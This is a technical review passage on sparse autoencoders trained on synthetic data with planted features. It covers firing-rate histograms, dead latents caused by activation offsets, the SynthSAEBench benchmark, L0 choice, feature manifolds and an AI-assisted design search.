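A rough calculation suggests that firing rates could be badly wrong as estimates of feature frequencies in the varied-rate data of Korznikov and colleagues. If a latent's encoder points exactly along one planted feature, that feature adds about 1 to the latent's input when it is active. About 20 other features are active on the same sample, and each typically has a similarity of about 0.1 with the latent, positive or negative, so together they add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

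Suppose the latent's threshold is set so that it fires exactly as often as the feature does. About half of its firings would be on the right samples if the feature is active on 3% of samples, but only about one in eight would be if the feature is active on 0.03%. Both latents would still be in the correct bar of the histogram.

This may also help explain why rare features are hard to learn. A latent learns only from samples on which it fires. If most of those samples don't contain its feature, they pull its direction towards whatever else they have in common. A frequent feature makes up a larger share of its latent's training samples, so the latent is more likely to stay aligned with it.

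A histogram that matches the planted one would therefore be only weak evidence of recovery, because false alarms and missed firings might cancel out. A stricter test would compare each latent with its feature sample by sample, as the correlation scores do. But correlation gives most weight to strong activations, so a latent can score well even if it also fires weakly on many samples where its feature is absent.

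### A constant offset and dead latents

The number of dead latents can also mislead. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* showed this with equally common features. Its generator planted 100 features in 50 dimensions and activated exactly five at random for each sample, so every feature had a firing rate of 5%. It then added the same large number to one dimension of every sample. This offset carries no information and does not change the planted firing rates.

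To see why the offset kills latents, split a latent's input into two parts:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the latent's encoder direction and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation vector. The first part is the same for every sample, and only the second depends on the features. If the offset is large and $\mathbf{w}$ points away from it, the first part is so negative that no sample can bring the total above zero, and the latent is dead before training starts. A latent that points along a large offset fires on every sample.

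The researchers measured the size of the offset with the ratio $\gamma=\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|/\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|$, where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. For randomly initialised latents, the constant part is roughly normal with a standard deviation proportional to $\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|$, and the varying part is roughly normal with one proportional to $\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|$. In 100,000 samples, the varying part rises to about 4.26 standard deviations at most. A latent is dead if its constant part is too negative for that to rescue it, which gives

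$$P(\text{dead})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. TopK adds another way to die, because a latent with a positive input may still never rank among the $k$ largest. In that case, the formula becomes approximately $\Phi(t-4.26/\gamma)$, where $t$ is the value that a fraction $k/n$ of a standard normal distribution exceeds, and $n$ is the width. With $k=5$ and 100 latents, as in this experiment, the formulas predict the following shares of dead latents before training:

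| Offset ratio $\gamma$ | Input never positive | Never in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 79% |
| 10 | 34% | 89% |
| 20 | 42% | 92% |
| 40 | 46% | 94% |

Simulations matched the first formula closely and the second once $\gamma$ exceeded about 3.

Training can revive dead latents, but some take much longer than others. In the runs with $\gamma=20$, latents that were dead only because their activations never ranked in the top five revived within about 200,000 steps, as the activations of the top-ranked latents shrank. Latents whose input was always negative could revive only if training adjusted the autoencoder's offset term to subtract $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. That took much longer for large offsets, and with $\gamma$ at 30 or more, between 75% and 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

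Setting the offset term to the average activation before training removed the problem. At $\gamma=40$, almost no latents died, and the average similarity with the planted features rose from 0.38 to 0.97.

Dead latents would also distort the rest of the histogram. Five latents must fire on each sample, so if 80 of the 100 are dead, the other 20 fire on an average of 25% of samples, five times the planted rate. A researcher who saw only the histogram might conclude that the data had about 20 very common features instead of 100 moderately common ones.

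The offset experiment undermines an early suggestion for estimating the number of features. In Conjecture's toy data, dead latents almost never appeared unless the autoencoder had more latents than there were features, and the researchers hoped to use this to choose the autoencoder's width for real models. But in the offset experiment, most latents could die even though there were only as many latents as features. A large number of dead latents may therefore reflect an offset, and doesn't by itself show that the network has few features.

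Real activations behave similarly. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of latents dead at the start was 0.89 for TopK. Centring the activations reduced this share from 83% to nearly zero in the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of molecules. Centring made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia, whose offsets are small.

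Latents can also be dead because a few directions contain most of the variance in the activations. In Evo 1, a model of DNA, 73% of latents were dead at the start even after centring removed the offset. Four of the 4,096 principal directions contained 99% of the variance, so TopK could select only latents aligned with those four.

A random network's activations could also have an offset, so researchers who compare it with a trained network should centre both sets of activations first. Otherwise, a difference in the number of dead latents might reflect only a difference in the average activations.

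### What the spare latents do

In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, three of the four designs left more than 2,900 planted features unmatched when firing rates varied across features. The autoencoders had as many latents as features, so a similar number of latents were left over. These might die, copy common features, or respond to mixtures of several features.

Choi and colleagues found that dead and duplicated latents often accompany poor recovery in their planted data. Latents that mix planted features are also likely when few latents die, because the active latents must still reconstruct the data. When BatchTopK explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, most of the explained variance must have come from latents that matched no planted feature.

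The spare latents could produce a hump that is absent from the planted data. Suppose the top 8% of features have matching latents that fire at the right rates. Those latents account for about 11 of the 20 firings per sample, leaving about nine for the other 2,944 latents. If the spare latents shared these firings equally, each would have a rate of 0.31%. The features they fail to match have a median rate of 0.03% and are spread evenly over almost four powers of ten. The histogram would then show a narrow hump at about ten times that median rate instead of a long, flat tail. If half of the spare latents died, the hump would move to 0.63%.

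Spare latents can also recur across training runs, which makes them easy to mistake for features. Marks and colleagues trained pairs of TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on data with 512 planted features and compared the two runs. Latents that were more similar across runs tended to be more similar to a planted feature, with a correlation of 0.63. But each autoencoder had a cluster of latents that closely matched latents in the other run but not any planted feature. The cluster contained about five or about 15 latents, depending on the random initial weights, and these latents fired much less often than the rest.

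Nanda's ultralow-density cluster also recurred in a second run, which Nanda took as a sign that it reflected something true about the model. In the synthetic data, similarly reproducible latents matched none of the planted features. The clusters may have different causes, since Nanda's was far larger and arose under an L1 penalty. Still, the synthetic data show that a rare latent can recur across runs without representing a feature.

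Across the settings that Choi and colleagues tested, agreement between runs predicted average recovery well, with a correlation of 0.90. But a high average can hide a few exceptions, so researchers who want to know whether the rare latents are real need to score those latents separately.

Korznikov and colleagues compare each planted feature's firing rate with its best similarity to a latent, but they don't describe a plot of learned rates against planted ones. The other experiments mostly score directions, correlations or dead latents. Researchers could make such a plot from the same kind of data. A latent that matches a feature would lie on the diagonal if it fires as often as the feature does. Latents without a match have no planted rate, so they would need a separate histogram. A long left tail in that histogram would show that an autoencoder can produce rarely firing latents without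 finding any rare features.

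## A large synthetic benchmark with correlated features

In most of the planted data so far, features fired independently. Features of real text depend on each other. For example, a passage about golden retrievers is also about dogs, and rarely about tax returns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to include such dependencies on a larger scale. It has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per sample. The dependencies also change how often the features fire, which complicates any comparison between planted and learned firing rates.

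### How the generator makes a sample

Each feature has a target firing probability from Zipf's law with an exponent of 0.5, so $p_i\propto i^{-0.5}$, rescaled to run from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. For each sample, the generator takes five steps:

1. It draws a number $g_i$ for every feature from a standard normal distribution, with slight correlations between features. Feature $i$ is provisionally on if $g_i$ exceeds the threshold $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold is 0.25 for a probability of 40% and 3.29 for 0.05%.
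2. It switches off every feature whose parent is off. There are 128 trees, in which each feature has four children, down to three levels below the root. The trees contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 have no parents or children.
3. If several children of the same parent are on, it keeps one at random and switches off the rest.
4. It gives each remaining feature a strength, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean between 5.0 for common features and 4.0 for rare ones. Negative values become zero. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
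5. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds a constant offset.

The correlations in the first step affect which features are on together. They don't affect how often each feature is provisionally on, because each $g_i$ taken alone still follows a standard normal distribution. With the benchmark's settings, the correlation between two of the $g_i$ is typically about 0.05, positive or negative. Two features that are each on 1% of the time then coincide about 40% more often than chance if the correlation is positive, or about 30% less often if it is negative.

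The feature directions are nearly at right angles to each other, but a feature and its closest neighbour typically have a cosine similarity of 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap about as much.

### How the hierarchy changes the planted rates

Without a correction, the trees would make most features far too rare. A child with a target of 2% whose parent fires on 10% of samples would fire on only 0.2%, and competition with its siblings would lower this further. The generator therefore raises the probability used in the first step:

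$$\tilde p_i=\frac{p_i}{p_{\text{parent}}}\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{p_j}{p_{\text{parent}}}\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the child's siblings. If all four children have a target of 2%, the fraction in front is 0.2 and the bracket is 1.6, so each child is provisionally on 32% of the time. After the generator has applied the parent and sibling rules, each fires on 1.97% of samples, which is very close to the target.

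Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe this correction as approximate and say that it greatly improves the match between target and actual rates. But some of the targets are impossible to meet. If the generator rescales Zipf's law linearly to fit the range, the last of the 128 roots has a target of 3.3% and each of its four children has a target of 1.3%. Only one child can be on at a time, and only when the root is on, so the children's rates can't add up to more than 3.3%, but their targets add up to 5.3%. The same problem affects all but about the first dozen roots, and most parents further down the hierarchy.

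The table compares the average targets with the highest averages the rules allow. These figures are calculated from the published settings and don't appear in the paper.

| Level | Features | Average target rate | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | 128 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Children | 512 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Grandchildren | 2,048 | 0.78% | 0.40% |
| Great-grandchildren | 8,192 | 0.25% | 0.10% |
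| Outside the trees | 5,504 | 0.08% | 0.08% |

The targets add up to 59 active features per sample, but the rules allow at most 37. The reported average of 34 is consistent with that limit, so the planted features probably fire much less often than the formula for $p_i$ implies. The rules also change the shape of the distribution. At the highest rates they allow, each level has four times as many features as the level above, and each feature fires a quarter as often. An exponent of 1 would produce that pattern, whereas an exponent of 0.5 would only halve the rate. Researchers comparing learned firing rates with planted ones should therefore count the planted firings, which the benchmark makes available, rather than rely on the formula.

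### Results for five designs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a width of 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect language models to always have more features than their autoencoders have latents. They trained five designs on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five random seeds per setting. Four of the designs appeared in earlier sections. The fifth, Matching Pursuit, has no separate encoder and selects its latents one at a time.

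Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score each design on several measures. For the matching score, they pair latents with planted features one to one and average the cosine similarity of the pairs. Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which its closest feature is active, recall is the share of that feature's firings on which the latent also fires, and F1 combines the two. About 25 of the 34 features active per sample are among the 4,096 most common, so an autoencoder that learned exactly those 4,096 should have an L0 of about 25.

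| Design | Matching score, L0 25 | F1, L0 25 | F1, L0 20 | Explained variance, L0 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| L1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Changing the seed moved these scores by less than 0.01, so most of the gaps are real on this data. Matryoshka finds the features best, even though it reconstructs the activations less well than most of the others. Its smallest nested group has 128 latents, the same as the number of roots, which may give it an advantage it wouldn't have on a language model.

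The ranking also depends on how the autoencoders are trained and scored. When Korznikov and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench with their own settings and a different similarity score, Matryoshka scored 0.31 at $k=20$, the lowest of four designs. BatchTopK scored 0.32, and TopK, which isn't in the table above, scored 0.64.

None of the five autoencoder designs comes close to perfect detection. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.97 when trained on the same activations with the correct labels. The activations therefore contain enough information to tell these features apart, and most of the autoencoders' errors must come from how they learn.

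### Firing too often or too rarely

Precision and recall determine how a latent's firing rate $q$ compares with its feature's rate $p$. The latent and the feature are active together on a fraction $q\times\text{precision}$ of samples. That fraction is also $p\times\text{recall}$, so

$$\frac{q}{p}=\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

A latent with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6 fires 1.5 times as often as its feature, while one with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.9 fires two thirds as often. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, so on average latents go from firing too rarely towards firing too often. The mean firing rate rises from 0.37% at an L0 of 15 to 1.1% at 45, while the planted features' rates stay the same.

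F1 also limits how wrong a firing rate can be. For a latent with an F1 of $F$, the ratio $q/p$ must lie between $F/(2-F)$ and $(2-F)/F$. At an F1 of 0.88, the latent fires at most 1.27 times as often as its feature. At 0.45, the limit is about 3.4 times. That is roughly half a power of ten, a small shift on a histogram that covers several.

As with the independent features earlier, a correct firing rate doesn't imply good detection. At an L0 of 25, all five designs have a mean firing rate of 0.61%, the same as the average for the 4,096 most common features, yet their F1 scores range from 0.45 to 0.88.

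BatchTopK and JumpReLU have a higher F1 at an L0 of 20 than at 25, even though 25 is supposedly the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to feature absorption, in which a latent for a general feature doesn't fire when a more specific latent already covers that feature. A "dog" latent might fire on most dogs but not on golden retrievers, because the "golden retriever" latent already includes the direction for dogs. Each sample then needs fewer latents, and the general latents fire less often than the features they represent.

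The benchmark's rules strongly encourage absorption. When the last root is on, each of its four children is provisionally on about 89% of the time under the corrected probabilities, so one of them nearly always stays on and the root almost never appears alone. An autoencoder can therefore add the root's direction to the four child latents instead of using a separate latent for the root. One of the most common features would then be missing from the histogram.

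*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared the two kinds of score on 35 autoencoders trained on the same benchmark. For most designs, F1 fell as L0 rose from 15 to 45, while the matching score stayed level or rose slightly. F1 counts it as an error whenever a latent fires and its feature is absent. The matching score ignores these errors because it depends only on the latent's direction. A researcher who chose L0 by the matching score would therefore tend to get latents that fire too often.

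Dead latents were a problem mainly at an L0 of 15, for BatchTopK and especially for Matryoshka. L1 and Matching Pursuit had none. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the dead latents did fire occasionally, but far less often than the cutoff for counting as dead. They take this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution. Even the rarest planted features are active several hundred times in the million samples used for this count, so these latents can't accurately detect any planted feature. The Matryoshka autoencoders had fewer dead latents when those in each nested group were trained on that group's own reconstruction error.

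### Good reconstruction from overlap

Matching Pursuit explains the most variance but has the lowest F1. It starts with the whole activation vector, picks the latent whose direction fits it best, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what remains. At an L0 of 25, it does this 25 times for every sample.

The procedure picks any direction that fits the remainder, whether or not the corresponding feature is active. A sample usually contains about nine active features that are too rare to be among the 4,096 most common, and some samples have fewer than 25 common ones. Later picks can fit what is left through small overlaps between directions. By a rough estimate, describing the 4,096 most common features perfectly and ignoring the rest would explain only about three quarters of the variance. Matching Pursuit explains 84%, so part of its advantage must come from fitting the rare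 features with latents meant for something else, or with latents that mix several features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by varying the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less variance, while Matching Pursuit explained more, even though its matching score and F1 fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit uses the overlap to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

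This complicates Choi and colleagues' finding that searching for the best combination of latents recovered nearly all planted features. The two results don't conflict directly, because their method also penalised total activation and their features didn't form a hierarchy. But a more powerful search doesn't guarantee more accurate firing rates.

### How a wrong L0 mixes features

The choice of L0 can also change what the latents represent. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each was active on 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2, and feature 0 was positively correlated with the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Another started from the correct solution and was trained with an L0 of 1.8, and its latents for features 1 to 4 each took on some of feature 0's direction. When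 feature 0 was negatively correlated with the others, those latents took on a negative amount of its direction.

Mixing helps because the autoencoder has too few active latents to describe everything in the sample. Suppose feature 0 is present 40% of the time overall but 70% of the time when feature 1 is present. If the autoencoder has no separate latent for feature 0, its reconstruction is more accurate on average when it includes feature 0 at 70% strength whenever feature 1's latent fires. The decoder's constant offset can supply 40%, and the latent's direction can add the other 30%.

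In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true directions with the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Training for good reconstruction thus favours the wrong directions when L0 is too low. The low L0 affected every latent, especially those for common features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct.

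These results concern the decoder, but mixing can also change firing rates. If the encoder learns the same mixture, the presence of feature 0 increases the activation of feature 1's latent, which may then fire when feature 1 is absent. A negative component would instead stop the latent from firing on some samples where it should. SynthSAEBench gives limited support for this, since stronger correlations between features slightly lowered F1 while raising explained variance for most designs.

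The L0 earlier in training matters as well as the final value. Raising it from 2 to the correct 11 left many latents wrong, but lowering it from 20 to 11 did no lasting harm.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the correct L0 in a real model by measuring how strongly the directions of typical inactive latents overlap with the activation vectors. The overlap should be close to zero when each latent represents one feature, and larger when latents mix features. In the toy data, it was lowest at the true L0. For BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it was lowest at an L0 of about 200 to 250, and accuracy at detecting concepts from a few latents peaked in roughly the same range. Most of the public autoencoders they checked had an L0 below 100.

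If they are right, many published histograms come from autoencoders whose latents mix correlated features and fire, on average, less than half as often as they should. But there may not be one correct mean firing rate. At an L0 of 750, some of the Gemma latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents in that autoencoder were firing too often and others too rarely.

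### One feature, many latents

SynthSAEBench gives each feature a single direction, but some features may need more than one. The time of year, for example, might be a circle in two dimensions, with December next to January. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) call such a curve or surface a "feature manifold" in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They used points from a circle to train autoencoders with an L1 penalty. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent fired on its own arc. Adding latents divided the circle more finely and kept lowering the loss a little until there were dozens of them.

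Suppose a circular feature is active on 1% of tokens and 24 latents tile it, each covering a tenth of the circle. This one feature then appears in the histogram as 24 entries, each with a firing rate of 0.1%. Counting each latent as a feature would overstate the number of features and understate how common they are.

Tiling could also leave rare features without latents. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to give each feature. They assume that the features' frequencies fall as $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. The best allocation is the one where an extra latent would reduce the total loss equally for every feature, which gives

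$$n_i\propto p_i^{\,1/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If $\beta$ is smaller, common features take up a growing share of the latents. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, yet an autoencoder with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

The allocation formula has a further consequence for histograms, which Michaud and colleagues don't discuss. If the latents for a feature share its firings equally, each has a firing rate proportional to

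$$\frac{p_i}{n_i}\propto p_i^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

For points on the surface of spheres in six to eight dimensions, the measured $\beta$ was about 0.05. At that value, if two features' frequencies differed a thousandfold, their latents' firing rates would differ by a factor of only 1.4. A long tail of feature frequencies would then look like a narrow hump in the distribution of firing rates.

There is good reason to doubt that this happens on a large scale. When the feature's strength also varied, so that the points filled a thick ring or shell, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension. For a circle, that means four latents, each of which would fire about half the time the feature is active. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic, and call this probably the strongest argument against the problem.

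They also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope autoencoders. Tiling should produce many latents with nearly the same direction. Some autoencoders had 10 to 100 latents whose similarity to a neighbour was above 0.97. In the one they examined closely, every such neighbour was dead, so the pairs were not sharing a feature's firings.

### A power law put in by hand

Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope autoencoders by firing rate and measured how fast the rate fell between the 100th and the 10,000th. They found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on logarithmic axes, and suggest that these would mean an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 if latents matched features one to one. But by their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be about −0.3 and −0.4. Those values would place these autoencoders among those that keep finding new features as they grow, but only if latents do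 match features one to one, which is in question.

The second slope is close to the exponent of 0.5 in SynthSAEBench, but this doesn't show that the benchmark resembles a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a power law because the frequencies of concepts in natural data tend to follow one. They didn't derive their exponent from a model's features, which nobody can observe. If an autoencoder trained on the benchmark had a histogram like those of language models, this would show that a planted power law can produce such a histogram, but not that language models have features with power-law frequencies, because other distributions might produce the same result. The latent slopes also match the planted rates poorly if the hierarchy makes those rates fall more steeply than the formula.

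The published variations of the benchmark don't show whether the learned firing rates reflect the planted ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the overlap, the correlations, the hierarchy and the spread of strengths. They also multiplied all the firing probabilities by a common factor, which preserves the power law. Their software can also give all features the same probability, or spread the probabilities uniformly over a range. Training the same autoencoder on each version and comparing the histograms would answer the question.

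Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also justify the benchmark as a lower-bound test, an argument that doesn't depend on the power law being right. Sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that activations are sums of a few feature directions, which is true by construction in the benchmark. A design that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model, where the assumption may be false. They add that the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including Matryoshka's good detection despite poor reconstruction and the reverse for Matching Pursuit.

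Failing the benchmark is stronger evidence about how a design will perform on a language model than passing it. A design that passes may still fail on a language model, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this, warning of "unknown unknowns" in real networks. A failure is not conclusive either, because the benchmark could be harder than a real model in some respects. For example, few real concepts have exactly four mutually exclusive subtypes, one of which is nearly always present.

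Conclusions from the benchmark can also change with the planted rates. Chanin tested whether designs with higher matching scores are also more accurate at detecting features outside the 4,096 most common ones. They shouldn't be, because the autoencoder isn't expected to have latents for those features. The correlation was weak with the standard firing probabilities (0.23) and with halved ones (0.13), but strong when the probabilities were 1.5 times as high (0.73). Chanin suggests that features that fire often enough can be detected through latents for other, correlated features. Each altered version was tested with only nine autoencoders, four of them controls, so the exact figures are uncertain.

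Scores on the benchmark have since risen quickly. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, by one of the benchmark's creators, describes leaving Claude to look for better designs with occasional hints. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, equal to logistic regression, and the matching score rose from 0.78 to 0.84. With only 4,096 latents, even a decoder trained on the true feature strengths reached a matching score of just 0.87. One change let the encoder correct its first choice of latents once, using what the reconstruction had missed. With more than three corrections, explained variance rose but the latents no longer followed the planted features well, much as with Matching Pursuit.

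A reader reported an F1 of 0.989 from another method, which checks each active latent after training and sets it to zero if it doesn't help the reconstruction. This removed about a third of the active latents, which lowered the mean firing rate by the same fraction. If many firings in a language model's autoencoder are also unnecessary, its firing-rate histogram is too far to the right, but the reader had not tried the method on such an autoencoder.

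The benchmark's creator suspects that Claude's improvements are partly tuned to this set of planted features. Early tests on language models gave mixed results, and the self-correcting encoder seemed to break at the setting that had worked best on the synthetic data.
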